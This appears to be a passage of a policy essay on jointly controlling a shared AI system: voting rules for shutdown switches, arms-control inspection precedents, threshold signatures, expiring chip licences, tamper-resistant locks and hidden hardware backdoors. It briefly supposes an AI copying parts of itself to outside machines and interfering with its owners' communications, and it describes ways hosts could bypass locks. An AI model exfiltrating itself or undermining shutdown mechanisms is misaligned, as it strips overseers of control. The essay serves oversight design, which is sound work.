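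The owners would also have to decide who should have a shutdown switch, and Kokotajlo expects long arguments over that. He thinks the major powers must have one because they won't otherwise comply with the deal, but he would not want North Korea to have one. Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could act together as a single approver of new rules. A shared system could use the same arrangement to give those states a say without adding dozens of switches.

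Canada and Mongolia could seize or destroy the data centres on their own soil, so each would in effect have a shutdown switch without being granted one. Kokotajlo sees this as part of the attraction for the hosts, who might also ask for a share of the data centres or to see what happens inside them. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the plan treats these countries as convenient locations when they are sovereign states with their own interests. He adds that making data centres vulnerable doesn't necessarily make the situation stable.

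Voters in the host countries might refuse as well. Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, quotes one reader who can't imagine Canadians letting China build thousands of data centres, especially if China chose Canada because the United States could easily attack it. Zvi doesn't think this is an especially hard part of the plan, provided the hosts benefit enough.

A shared system would need host countries too. If its owners put a vital part of it in a neutral country to keep it out of one another's control, that country would also be able to halt the system.

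## The case for supermajorities, outside tie-breakers and mixed rules

A supermajority rule leaves the decision to an owner between the least worried, who decides under unanimity, and the most worried, who decides under the any-party rule. If the three owners with danger thresholds of 10, 30 and 60 percent need two votes for a halt, the system stops when *p* reaches 30 percent. In general, if a halt needs *m* votes, the system stops when *p* reaches the *m*-th lowest threshold.

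That stopping point is hard for an outsider to move. Suppose someone bribes the least worried holder, and its threshold rises from 60 to 95 percent. Under unanimity the system then runs until 95 percent, but under the two-of-three rule it still stops at 30. Bribing the most worried holder instead does more damage, because the thresholds become 30, 60 and 95 percent. The system then stops at 60, which is still a threshold chosen by an honest holder.

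By the earlier counts, an attacker facing a two-of-three rule has to win over two holders, whether to shut down a safe system or to keep a dangerous one running. No single holder can cause either error, whereas unanimity and the any-party rule each let one holder cause one of them.

### Why two rivals need more holders

Two states with one vote each can't use a supermajority rule short of unanimity, because the only majority of two is both of them. Unequal votes don't help much. Suppose the United States has three votes and China has two. If a halt takes one or two votes, either state can order it alone. If it takes four or five, both must agree. The only new possibility is a threshold of three, which lets the United States order a halt alone and leaves China unable to order or prevent one.

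A third holder makes a two-of-three rule possible, but its vote matters only when the rivals disagree. If both want a halt, they already have two votes, and if neither does, the third holder's vote isn't enough. So the third holder alone decides every dispute between the rivals. With three outside holders and a threshold of three out of five, a rival that wants a halt over the other's objection has to persuade two outsiders, so no single outsider can decide the dispute alone.

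It is difficult to find outsiders whom both rivals trust. An ally of one rival would be the hardest for the other to accept, because its vote is the easiest to predict. Beijing, for example, might see a European seat as a second American vote. A neutral state probably trades with both rivals, so either could put pressure on it. A host country can already cut off electricity to the data centres on its soil, so giving it a vote would bring that ability under the treaty. But if the hosts were Canada and Mongolia, as in *AI 2040*, each would have a much stronger neighbour watching how it voted.

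Aarne and Petrie add that some multinational companies might have enough leverage to negotiate for a vote. They also consider dividing a state's votes among several independent representatives, who could disagree with one another. They expect governments to make their representatives vote as a bloc, so dividing the votes would make no difference.

An international official might be easier to accept as a tie-breaker. The *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996), for example, forbids its director-general and staff to take instructions from any government. But if such an official had the deciding vote, the rivals would fight over the appointment. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a director-general whom the United States and China appoint by consensus. Recalling the official would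 apparently also require both countries, so neither could dismiss someone on its own for an unwelcome vote. However, the four-year term can be renewed once, which gives an official who wants a second term a reason to avoid offending either government. A single longer term would remove that reason.

### A veto in all but name

Aarne and Petrie discuss majority voting as a way to set the rules on AI chips. If a state lacks the votes to block a new rule, a coalition of the others could use one to slow down a type of chip or model used mainly by that state, perhaps because of a political quarrel or to make a leading AI developer share its technology. Aarne and Petrie see no clear way to guarantee neutral rules, so they expect major states to bargain for enough votes to block any rule they dislike.

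The same bargaining would probably decide the voting rule for a shared system. Suppose the United States and China have four votes each and five other holders have one each, making 13. If a halt takes nine votes, one rival and all five outsiders can order it over the other rival's objection. If it takes ten, that group is one vote short, so every halt needs both rivals and at least two outsiders. That is harder than getting a halt under the unanimity rule with only the two rivals as holders.

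The result doesn't depend on these numbers. If each rival can block a halt, the system can't be halted until both agree, and the outsiders can only add to the number of votes required. If the system needs ten of the 13 votes to keep *running*, either rival can stop it by refusing, which is an any-party rule for the two of them. Giving each rival a veto therefore brings back one of the two rules that the extra holders were supposed to replace.

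Without vetoes, two holders can coerce a third. Aarne and Petrie describe three major states that must renew the rules on their chips by majority vote. Any two can refuse to renew, let the chips lock down, and make demands of the third, which would presumably consider this extortion. Aarne and Petrie note that some people might welcome such pressure as a way to make a reluctant state share the benefits of AI or accept stricter safety rules.

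Limits on what a majority may decide would make losing a vote less frightening. Aarne and Petrie consider building such limits into the chips, but they think it would be hard to define precisely which rules disadvantage a particular state. A baseline of permitted computing would also make losing less harmful, though they doubt that a major state would accept being shut out of frontier AI research indefinitely.

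### Can any procedure satisfy both rivals?

In *AI 2040*, a training practice is banned everywhere once most nations, weighted by bargaining power, agree that it is unsafe. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that this only describes states using their strength, and that nothing about it makes wise decisions likely. The essay's author doubts that any procedure would suit both powers and doesn't think the lack of one is an oversight. If other nations had votes, one of the two powers would have to let them break ties. In a later comment, the author doubts that democracies other than the United States would get much say, because China would object to a system in which it could be outvoted.

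In a reply beneath the essay, the plan's side says the planners debated how much structure to impose and decided to leave it loose, but would gladly adopt a better procedure if someone proposed one. They argue that even without one, open research and reciprocal switches would improve on the present situation, and governments could handle disputes case by case. The essay's author answers that the loose structure is itself an obstacle to getting the deal signed.

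The reply is a reasonable defence of *AI 2040*, where each country has its own AI industry and can carry on while the presidents argue. It is weaker for a shared system, which is either running or stopped while its owners argue. The owners need at least a rule that determines which.

The claim that no procedure could suit both states also looks too strong, because the United States and China once agreed on a voting rule for an intrusive power that each feared the other would misuse.

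### Two rules for inspections

Two arms control treaties let a state demand an inspection on another's territory. Under one, the inspection goes ahead unless a council of member states votes to stop it, while the other requires such a council to approve it.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX*, any member state can request a "challenge inspection" of any site in another. The inspection goes ahead unless, within 12 hours, three quarters of the Executive Council's members vote against it because they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. The council has 41 members, according to Space War's *Western powers seek condemnation of Syria over sarin attacks* (2020), so stopping an inspection takes 31 votes. If the accuser and the accused both sit on the council, 39 members can vote, and the inspection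 goes ahead if any nine of them don't vote against it.

Under the test ban treaty, by contrast, at least 30 of the council's 51 members must approve an inspection request within 96 hours. Again, the two states concerned may not vote. If both have seats, 20 of the remaining 49 members can block the inspection.

Members who abstain or miss the vote therefore help the accuser under the chemical weapons rule and the accused under the test ban rule.

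The test ban figure was a compromise between the United States and China. The United States wanted inspections to go ahead unless a majority of the council objected, because evidence of a test can disappear quickly. China, India, Pakistan, Russia, Israel and others feared harassment and spying, so they wanted inspections to require approval from two thirds or three quarters of the council. The Acronym Institute's history of the negotiations, *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997), calls the first approach "red light" and the second "green light".

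The chairman of the talks proposed approval by a simple majority, or 26 votes. American negotiators said they could accept that, but China refused and made clear that it couldn't sign without a higher threshold. Both powers had called the inspection rules a potential treaty-breaker, but they settled after further talks in August 1996, when the United States accepted a threshold of 30.

Nobody has used either rule. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW, 2025) reported that no member had requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997. The test ban treaty has never entered into force, so its council doesn't exist. The United States and China have signed but not ratified it. The compromise was good enough for them to sign, but that is weaker evidence than a working council would be.

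The chemical weapons record is more informative but ambiguous. In 28 years, no state has abused the power to request a challenge inspection, though states could have used it almost at will, and none has used it in a serious case. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the American-led coalition should have requested an inspection after the chemical attack on Douma in April 2018. The coalition instead launched airstrikes a week after the attack. States have also used less confrontational methods, such as asking the OPCW's staff to investigate. One OPCW team concluded in 2020 that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in 2017.

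An easy trigger may therefore produce few false alarms and still leave real ones unanswered. Inspections are only loosely comparable to pausing a shared system, because an inspection mostly inconveniences the accused, while a pause would hurt every owner, including the one that ordered it.

### Different thresholds for different steps

The test ban treaty doesn't use one threshold throughout. Once an inspection has begun, the votes required depend on the step:

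| Decision | Votes required out of 51 | If the council does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Start an inspection | 30 to approve | No inspection |
| Continue after the first progress report | 26 to stop | It continues |
| Drill for samples | 26 to approve | No drilling |
| Extend beyond 60 days | 26 to approve | It ends on schedule |
| End early, if the inspectors recommend it | 34 to refuse | It ends |

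Two earlier drafts, from Iran and Australia, went further. Both made a brief first visit easy to start but required two thirds of the council to approve a longer, more intrusive one.

The owners of a shared system could treat halts the same way. The following rule is an illustration, not a published proposal. It assumes five holders: the United States, China, the European Union, a group of smaller states voting as one, and an international technical body.

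1. Any holder can pause the system for four days.
2. Three of the five can extend the pause by 30 days, and can do so again when it runs out.
3. Deleting the model takes all five.

Suppose China's monitors find signs that the system has been copying parts of itself to outside machines. On a Monday, China pauses the system in both countries. Hospitals switch to their backups, and joint investigators examine the model. On Friday the holders vote. The system restarts unless at least two other holders side with China, in which case it stays off for a month, even if the United States objects. During that month the investigators might trace the copying to a harmless backup routine, or they might find enough to persuade the Americans to delete the model, which can't be done without their agreement.

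The threshold rises at each step because a false halt becomes more expensive. Suppose a four-day pause costs $100 billion, an extension $2 trillion and a deletion $10 trillion. With $50 trillion of damage at stake, as in the earlier example, the pause is worthwhile at a 0.2 percent probability of danger, the extension at 4 percent and the deletion at 20 percent. The 20 percent figure is probably too low, because a pause has already removed much of the danger and deletion removes only what remains, such as the risk that someone steals the model or restarts it in secret. Requiring more holders to agree is a crude way of demanding stronger evidence without requiring them to agree on a probability.

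Under this rule, a holder could halt the system indefinitely by ordering a new pause every time the old one expired. Limiting each holder to one pause per year would cap the total at 20 days. The owners could also copy the test ban treaty's penalties for frivolous requests, which include paying the costs and temporarily losing the right to make requests.

Four days may also be too short to learn anything. Test ban inspectors have up to six days to reach the country, and their first report can come 25 days after the council approves the inspection. Inspectors who already worked inside the data centres would be faster, but finding a hidden goal in a model could still take them months. A longer first pause would give them more time but let a hostile owner do more harm.

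Australia's draft of the test ban treaty suggests a way to choose between these risks. An inspection requested on the basis of data from the shared monitoring network would go ahead unless two thirds of the council objected. If the request relied only on a state's own intelligence, two thirds would have to approve it. The owners of a shared AI system could likewise allow a pause of several weeks when the joint monitors report a problem, but only a few days when one government cites evidence that it won't show the others.

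A rival would probably fight the monthly extensions hardest, because three holders could renew a pause forever. The outvoted owner could still veto the model's deletion but couldn't use it. One remedy is a fallback, like Aarne and Petrie's baseline rules, that would let an owner keep running the previous model during a pause, provided that model didn't have the same fault.

### Who must agree to a restart

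In the example, the system restarts unless three holders vote to keep it off. The owners could instead keep it off until three vote to restart it. If there are five holders and all of them vote, the two rules give the same result, since either side needs three votes to win.

They differ when someone is missing. Suppose two holders want the system off, two want it on, and a cable failure has cut off the fifth. Under the first version it restarts, because only two holders voted to extend the pause. Under the second it stays off, because only two voted to restart. The first is risky with an AI that might be able to interfere with its owners' communications. The second allows a holder that benefits from the stoppage to prolong it by staying away. (The "snapback" clause in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran relied on a default of this kind to restore sanctions.)

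Requiring too many votes for a restart can also undo the rest of the rule. If all five holders had to approve, any one of them could turn its four-day pause into a permanent halt. Owners who want the first pause to be temporary and easy to trigger therefore can't require unanimity to end it.

Scher and colleagues accept that one state could make a stoppage permanent, though for a different purpose. Their agreement would ban large AI training runs and monitor medium-sized ones. If a country discovers a run above the limits, it must stop the run, which can resume only if the agreement's technical body approves. The United States and China can each veto that body's decisions, so either can keep the run stopped. A long stoppage delays research, and if the same rule applied to a shared system, it would also cut off services that people already depend on.

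The veto also seems to apply to safety pauses. The technical body can order a pause in a monitored run if the model shows worrying abilities, but the draft makes no exception for such orders, so read literally it lets either government veto them alone. The owners of a shared system would have to specify whether a veto applies to stopping, restarting, or both.

### Votes and exits in two draft treaties

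Two draft treaties from 2025 differ sharply on how much power to give a majority. Both aim to prevent superintelligence, so neither covers a shared system, but they give some idea of how supporters of a strong treaty would divide the votes.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, proposes a council of 15. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats, and the other members of the treaty elect the remaining ten. No member has a veto, so the United States and China could vote together and still lose. Eight votes are enough to order an inspection, and two thirds of the council can exempt activities such as medical research from the limits on training.

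Scher and colleagues' draft came out in November 2025 and reuses much of the text, but its council initially has only two members, the United States and China, and both must agree to every active decision. Other states may join some discussions without a vote. Scher and colleagues say this reflects geopolitical reality and that fewer decision-makers can change the rules more quickly. Aarne and Petrie would also predict this design, since it gives the major states their veto and removes the tie-breaker.

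Both drafts contain a small version of the mixed rule. In an emergency, the director-general can tighten the limits on AI training immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. In the 15-member version, a majority can keep the change in force even if Washington and Beijing disagree, while in the two-member version either government can let it expire.

The If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies draft requires less agreement for the most drastic step than for an inspection, the reverse of what the mixed rule would suggest. An inspection takes a majority of the council, but a single state with credible evidence of a forbidden project may sabotage or bomb another's AI hardware as a last resort, and the council reviews the attack afterwards. This makes sense to people who think that one missed halt could kill everyone and that a vote might take too long. Owners who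 depended on the hardware would be less likely to accept it.

The same draft lets a state leave after 12 months' notice. During that year it must hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips, and even after leaving it remains open to attack if it tries to build superintelligence. If the other owners could enforce it, a similar clause for a shared system would stop an outvoted owner from leaving during a pause and restarting the part of the system on its own soil.

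If the rivals rely on one neutral state to break ties and it leaves, the two of them must choose between requiring unanimity for a shutdown and letting either one halt the system. They would have to choose without a tie-breaker, and possibly during the dispute that drove the neutral state out. The treaty would need to name a replacement in advance; otherwise the neutral state could extract concessions from both rivals by threatening to leave.

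## Building the rule into cryptographic keys

A treaty's voting rule works only while the owners choose to follow it. An outvoted government could keep its part of the shared system running, and the others would have to persuade or punish it. If the chips ran only with enough valid cryptographic signatures, that government would first have to bypass the signature check.

Aarne and Petrie count this among the main advantages of rules built into chips. No state could rewrite the rules alone, so none could suddenly abandon the agreement. A state with its own chip factories could still leave gradually by making chips without locks, but the others would have time to react. A weaker owner would also have some assurance that its vote will still count in ten years.

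### Splitting a secret

The mathematics comes from *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979), which begins with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want to lock up their documents so that any six of them can open the cabinet but no five can. With ordinary padlocks, they would need 462 locks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys. Shamir's solution uses points on a curve instead.

Two points determine a straight line, but one point doesn't. Suppose the secret is 5, and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. A dealer picks a random slope, say 3, and writes down the line 5 + 3*x*. The secret is the value at *x* = 0, and each holder receives the value at another point:

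| Holder | *x* | Share |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 8 |
| China | 2 | 11 |
| Neutral state | 3 | 14 |

The arithmetic is modulo 17, which means that numbers wrap round to 0 after 16, like hours on a clock.

Any two holders can work out the secret. The line rises by 3 from the American point to the Chinese point, so one step back from 8 gives 5. It rises by 6 over the two steps from the American point to the neutral point, which is again 3 per step and gives 5. From the Chinese point to the neutral point it also rises by 3, and two steps back from 11 gives 5.

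One share reveals nothing. The United States knows that the line has the value 8 at *x* = 1, but every possible secret from 0 to 16 fits exactly one such line. If the secret were 10, for example, the slope would be 15, because 10 + 15 = 25, which wraps round to 8. Since the dealer chose the slope at random, all 17 secrets remain equally likely, and no amount of computing power can narrow them down. (A real key is a far larger number, so nobody could find it by trying every possibility.)

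Thresholds above two need curves instead of lines. It takes *k* points to determine a polynomial of degree *k* − 1, so *k* holders must cooperate. With a threshold of three out of five, the holders can still recover the key if they lose any two shares, and the key stays secret if a thief steals any two.

The dealer can also replace the shares without changing the secret by choosing a new line that starts from 5. With a slope of 9, the new shares are 14, 6 and 15. A thief who stole the old American share, 8, and later the new Chinese one, 6, would calculate a secret of 10 instead of 5. If the owners replace their shares every month, a thief has to steal enough of them within the same month.

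### Signing without assembling the key

Someone has to put the shares of a split key together to sign a licence, and that person then has the whole key. In Shamir's example, a company's cheque-signing machine rebuilds the key from cards that the executives carry, signs the cheque and destroys the key. Rival states would have trouble agreeing on who should build such a machine. They would also have to trust the dealer, who splits the key and so knows it from the start.

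Threshold signatures avoid this. Each holder uses its share of the key to compute part of the signature, and the parts combine into the signature that the whole key would have produced.

In a simplified version, the states sign a message by multiplying the key by a number derived from the message, here 4. The key in the example above is twice the American share minus the Chinese share, or 2 × 8 − 11 = 5, so the signature should be 4 × 5 = 20, which wraps round to 3. The United States computes 4 × 2 × 8 = 64, which wraps round to 13, and China computes −4 × 11 = −44, which wraps round to 7. The two parts add up to 20, which wraps round to 3, so the states have produced the correct signature without assembling the key. An observer here could work back from 13 to the American share, so real schemes add random numbers to each part.

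This technology is fairly mature. *RFC 9591* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues) specifies FROST, a scheme in which the holders produce a signature in two rounds. In January 2026 the US standards agency, NIST, invited cryptographers to submit threshold schemes for public analysis. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) includes methods for generating a key jointly, which would remove the need for a dealer. NIST scheduled 24 preview talks on proposed submissions for September and October.

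A simpler option is for the chip to count separate signatures. Petrie and Aarne (2025) give a short program for this in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the engineering companion to their work on treaties. The chip stores each holder's public key, which can check signatures but not make them. It ignores signatures from anyone else and any second signature from the same holder, and accepts the document once it has counted *k* valid signers.

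Rivals might prefer separate signatures, which are simpler and show which states signed. A threshold signature normally looks the same whichever holders produced it, so after a disputed halt the owners couldn't tell from the licence who had kept the system running.

Threshold signatures make it easier to change the membership, since the owners can issue new shares while the chips keep the same public key. But a state that leaves can keep its old share. Old shares still work with one another, so the remaining owners must destroy their old ones.

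### Rules for different kinds of holder

If the treaty requires signatures from both rivals, or from one rival and two neutral states, the owners can enforce this rule by splitting the key twice.

They first split the key three ways as before, giving 8 to the United States, 11 to China and 14 to a group of three neutral states. They then split the 14 among the neutral states with a second line, 14 + 6*x*, which gives them 3, 9 and 15. Any two neutral states can recover the 14, and with either rival's share they can then recover the key, 5. Without a rival, even all three neutral states can recover only the 14, which reveals nothing about the key.

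If this key signs the operating licence, a group can halt the system if its refusal leaves too few signers. With three neutral states, the groups that can halt the system are the same ones that can keep it running. Both rivals can halt it together, and so can one rival and two neutral states, because the other rival would have only one neutral state left to sign with. With five neutral states, if a rival and any two of them could still sign, a rival would need four of them to halt the system over the other rival's objection. Negotiators who added neutral states to make the rule fairer could make a halt much harder without noticing.

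Shamir also describes giving important holders more shares. Each rival could have two shares and each neutral state one, with four needed to sign. With three neutral states, this produces the same rule. Adding a fourth would let the neutral states sign without either rival, unless the owners also changed how many shares each state holds. Splitting the key twice avoids this problem.

### Letting the licence run out

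The holders could use their key to sign a command to stop, but the command has to reach the chips. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, points out that there is no reliable way to send one to shielded chips in an unknown place without an internet connection. A host government could also unplug the cable, or the AI could interfere with the network. Petrie's design therefore stops a chip unless the holders keep renewing its licence:

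1. When the chip powers on, its usage allowance is zero.
2. The chip generates a random number and sends it to the holders.
3. The holders sign a licence for that number, so nobody can reuse an old one.
4. The chip checks the signature and adds to its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up some of the allowance, and the chip stops working when none is left.

Blocking the messages now causes a halt instead of preventing one, but a broken cable can also halt a system that is working properly. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or couriers carrying storage devices as a backup.

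The length of the licence determines how quickly the holders can stop the system. Suppose each licence lasts four days and the chips renew it daily. They always have at least three days left, so a two-day network failure does no harm. But if the holders decide to halt the system, it can run for another three to four days. A two-day licence would cut that delay to between one and two days, but a two-day network failure would then stop the whole system. The owners could ease this tradeoff by combining a signed stop command, which would immediately halt any chips that received it, with an expiring licence, which would halt the rest.

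The licence also has to limit time rather than operations. *Technical Options* warns that if it counts a chip's operations, an operator could secretly leave chips idle and save their allowance for later. A secure clock would prevent this. Expiry has to stop the chip completely. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licences whose expiry either shuts a chip down or only slows it. In a RAND proposal that Ansari (2026) reviews in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, chips without a licence run at 1 percent of full performance. That might deter a smuggler, but a million such chips would still do as much work as 10,000 normal ones.

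Losing the key would make a halt permanent. If the system needs a signature from every holder, one government could destroy its share and the others could never sign another licence. Petrie's chips have the public key wired into their circuits, so the owners couldn't simply switch to a new one. He recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places. But in a shared system, a holder would lose its veto if a rival could open its backup, and restricting access to the holder wouldn't stop it from destroying every copy.

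The lock can enforce the holders' decision, but the holders have to judge whether the system is dangerous. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a model for governing AI agents, also separates decision from enforcement. People decide slowly whether to issue a licence, and the hardware then enforces their decision quickly. Authority lies with whoever controls the signing key.

### How the chips would receive new rules

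A flexHEG chip would also need occasional rule updates, because AI changes and engineers find bugs. In Aarne and Petrie's basic design, the factory sets the approvers' public keys in the chip when it assembles the device, so the chip can check that every approver has signed an update. The three-month lifetime mentioned earlier is only an example, and the first versions might last a month so that engineers could fix mistakes quickly.

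If the approvers can't agree on the next update, some of them, perhaps a majority, can extend the current one. This keeps a single approver from using the threat of a shutdown to get its way, but it also changes the halting rule. Suppose there are five approvers, all of whom must sign new rules, but any three can extend the old ones. The system then stops only if three refuse to extend, although one refusal is enough to block an update. The extension clause would therefore decide who can halt the system, even though negotiators might treat it as a technicality.

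If nobody extends the update, the chip could fall back on baseline rules instead of shutting down. Aarne and Petrie suggest that these rules could allow any computation on a small cluster with a slow network connection, and certain jobs that the authorities had permanently approved, such as running a model they had found to be safe. Hospitals might keep working this way during a halt. But if the approved model later proved dangerous, a halt could not stop it. *Technical Options* raises a similar problem with security flaws in the baseline, which nobody could fix without the users' cooperation.

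To make sure operators install updates, Petrie and Aarne would have each licence specify the oldest acceptable version of the rules. A chip with an older version wouldn't run. They also note that an update could change who approves later ones. If three of five approvers could pass such an update, they could remove the other two and take control of the switch. The design allows different thresholds for different kinds of update, so the owners could require unanimity for changes to the list of approvers and a smaller majority for routine adjustments.

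### Signing twice

The power to extend old rules could let a state agree to strict rules in public while secretly extending the old ones for its own data centres, a danger that also arose with the unanimity rule. Chips that receive the extension cannot detect that a newer update exists. Aarne and Petrie propose three remedies, which the owners could combine.

The owners could require more signatures for an extension. If three of five approvers must sign, an approver who wants to cheat needs two accomplices. But a higher requirement also makes it easier for a few approvers to block the extension and shut the system down.

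Chips could also report which version of the rules they have and be protected against reverting to an older one. Inspectors could then check every chip they knew about, but a government might claim that some chips had been lost in transit when it had moved them to a secret data centre. Denying licences to the missing chips would help, unless that government could sign the licences itself.

The most ambitious remedy would keep each approver's private key inside a secure device that numbers every document it signs and won't sign two that conflict. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research. *Technical Options* adds that proving an approver did *not* sign something would probably require evidence from every device containing its key. This makes Petrie's backups risky, because someone with a hidden copy of the key outside such a device could sign anything.

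If a shared system needs every owner's signature to run, any owner can halt it by refusing to sign.

### Copies of the model

The locks control chips, and a stolen copy of the model can run on chips without them. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) notes that current chips don't have such licensing and that many can't add it later. But an earlier proposal, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), estimates that some existing chips, probably including Nvidia's H100, could support licences within a year through changes to their firmware, the basic software that runs the hardware. It also says that an attacker with expensive equipment might defeat the licensing, though perhaps not on thousands of chips.

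Waiting for new hardware would take longer. *Technical Options* estimates that chips with built-in flexHEG hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace other chips in frontier AI development, counting from when manufacturers start work. The old chips would still exist after that. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) predicts that they will operate for years with few or no guarantees.

The owners could make copies harder to obtain. Aarne and Petrie suggest that locked chips could send advanced models only to other chips that prove they have the right rules installed. This would block the usual way of moving a model out of a data centre, but it couldn't recall a copy that had already escaped.

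Governments could also track the unlocked chips. A register would record who owns them, and timed signals could show roughly where they are, because no signal travels faster than light. The US Congress is considering a Chip Security Act that would require location checks to prevent smuggling. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirement "potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said that Nvidia's staff had privately told him they could do it (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Tracking might help the AI's owners find a stolen copy, but they would still need inspectors, police or soldiers to stop it.

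### A host that breaks the lock

A government that hosts part of the shared system can give its engineers unlimited time with the chips. If it opposes a halt, it might try to remove the locks and keep its part running.

Petrie proposes putting thousands of small locks in each chip, each controlling a function the chip needs, such as addition or data routing. An attacker would have to disable most of the locks without damaging neighboring circuits. Each lock needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up about 0.5 percent of an H100. The locks would contain only public keys, so an attacker could not steal a secret from them.

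Petrie designed this mainly to resist a secret, non-state project with a budget of around $1 billion. He treats resisting a government that openly attacks chips in its possession as a more ambitious goal. But such an attack is the obvious threat to a shared system, because a host that rejects a halt has no need to hide what it is doing.

The choice of enclosure matters for the same reason. A tamper-evident enclosure shows inspectors that someone has opened it. A tamper-responsive one also disables the chip, for instance by blowing tiny fuses. Ansari argues that governments should aim for reliable evidence of tampering, as nuclear inspectors do, because absolute protection isn't realistic. Such evidence may be enough for an agreement that relies on retaliation, but not for a halt, since the system would keep running after the other owners learned that the host had broken the lock.

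Petrie and Aarne agree that guarantees about future use need a tamper-responsive enclosure. They found only four devices with the highest rating under the relevant US standard, and nobody has publicly broken them. It is unclear whether the devices would withstand an attack by a state, and none was designed for the heat and size of an AI chip.

### Hidden backdoors

A designer or manufacturer could also build in a backdoor that would let it run chips after a halt, or shut down a rival's chips without the agreed signatures. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing suspicions that America's National Security Agency weakened two encryption standards. They think rivals could detect most such weaknesses in software by reviewing an open design and demanding a reason for every choice. Physical defences are harder to check because the science behind them is less developed. Petrie also proposes that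 inspectors take apart a random sample of finished chips.

If the rivals still don't trust the result, each could build its own version of a component. In the earlier proposal, the chip has two security processors, one from each bloc, and locks whenever their outputs differ. Neither bloc could use a backdoor in its own processor to keep the chip running, but either could lock the chip by making its processor produce a wrong output. The mechanism that compares the outputs would also need protection, perhaps inside two nested enclosures, one built by each bloc.

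*Technical Options* suggests using three processors and following any two that agree. No single maker could then stop the chip or keep it running. But both rivals would have to trust the maker of the third processor, so they would again need to find a neutral tie-breaker.

Each bloc could instead build the enclosures for the other's chips, since it would want them to be hard to open. Aarne and Petrie think this could work for enclosures but not for the processors inside, because a bloc could hide a flaw in the licensing mechanism and use it to restrict its rival's chips.

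### Would the rivals keep the agreement?

Locks make cheating harder, but the rivals also need to prefer keeping the agreement. In the notation of Aarne and Petrie's model, which appeared earlier in a simple form, cooperation is worth 1 and is stable if

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1.

U(W) is the value of winning the race, P(doom) is the probability of catastrophe, and P(W|D) is the probability that the first side to cheat wins if there is no catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie set U(W) at 1.5 and P(doom) at 0.1, so cheating is worthwhile only if P(W|D) exceeds 1/1.35, or about 0.74. If there is no catastrophe, a government that cheats first would therefore need to be about three times as likely to win as to lose.

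They set the value of winning at 1.5 as a compromise. A state that wanted as many resources as possible might set it between 2 and 10, while one content with its present position might set it near 1. They based their 10 percent chance of catastrophe on a 2023 survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave at least a 5 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. They assume that an uncontrolled race would be riskier than that.

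The model also includes a cut-off above which cheating never pays, however likely the cheat is to win. Aarne and Petrie give it as P(doom) > 1/U(W), but this doesn't follow from their formula. If the cheat is certain to win, P(W|D) is 1, and the condition becomes U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) < 1. The cut-off is therefore

P(doom) > 1 − 1/U(W).

| U(W) | Published cut-off | Correct cut-off |
|---|---|---|
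| 1.5 | 67% | 33% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 25% | 75% |

The error understates stability when winning is worth less than 2 and overstates it when winning is worth more. Suppose winning is worth 4, the risk of catastrophe is 30 percent, and the chance of winning is even. Cheating is then worth 4 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 1.4, which is more than 1, yet the published cut-off implies that nobody would cheat. The result of 0.74 comes from the original formula, so the error doesn't affect it.

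The assumption that defeat is no better than catastrophe has a larger effect. Aarne and Petrie accept that a state would probably rather lose to other humans than have AI destroy it. If losing is worth 0.2 instead of zero, the 0.74 falls to about 0.70, and cheating becomes a little more tempting.

### Why checking might be more stable than locking

Aarne and Petrie use the model to compare two kinds of agreement. In one, chips only provide evidence that each side is following the rules, and in the other, they enforce the rules. Aarne and Petrie think checking alone would probably be more stable, even though enforcement seems safer.

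If the chips only provide evidence, the other side can abandon the rules as soon as it detects cheating, so the cheater gains little and P(W|D) stays near 0.5. With the earlier figures, cheating is then worth 1.35 × 0.5 = 0.675, which is below 1. If the chips enforce the rules, the cheater may have spent years finding a way around them, while its rival's chips are still locked. If that raises P(W|D) to 0.8, cheating is worth 1.08 and the agreement is no longer stable. A software flaw that unlocked huge numbers of chips at once would be especially dangerous.

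Checking also has a serious weakness. As in *AI 2040*, both sides would have so much computing that a race after a collapse could be very fast. In the model, this danger makes cheating less attractive, but it would make an actual collapse worse. Aarne and Petrie also accept that enforcement would be more stable if a few hours of cheating could bring a decisive advantage, though in April 2025 they didn't find that plausible.

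The comparison applies only partly to a shared system. Inspectors can report that the system is dangerous, but stopping it over a host's objection requires some kind of lock. The comparison still shows that a broken lock can be worse than none. If one owner has secretly unlocked its part, a halt would shut down the other owners' parts and leave that owner with the only working system. The owners would therefore have to inspect the locks regularly and be able to suspend the arrangement if they found that someone had broken one.

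### What engineers have built

The cryptography is much more mature than the hardware. Forecasting AI Futures' *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* reports that developers demonstrated an early flexHEG prototype in November 2024, when projects in the field received about $4 million in funding, but that the technology wasn't ready for use. *Technical Options* describes an existing prototype that measures a chip's power consumption in detail. These measurements could help show what the chip is doing, but the prototype isn't a shutdown switch that several owners control together.

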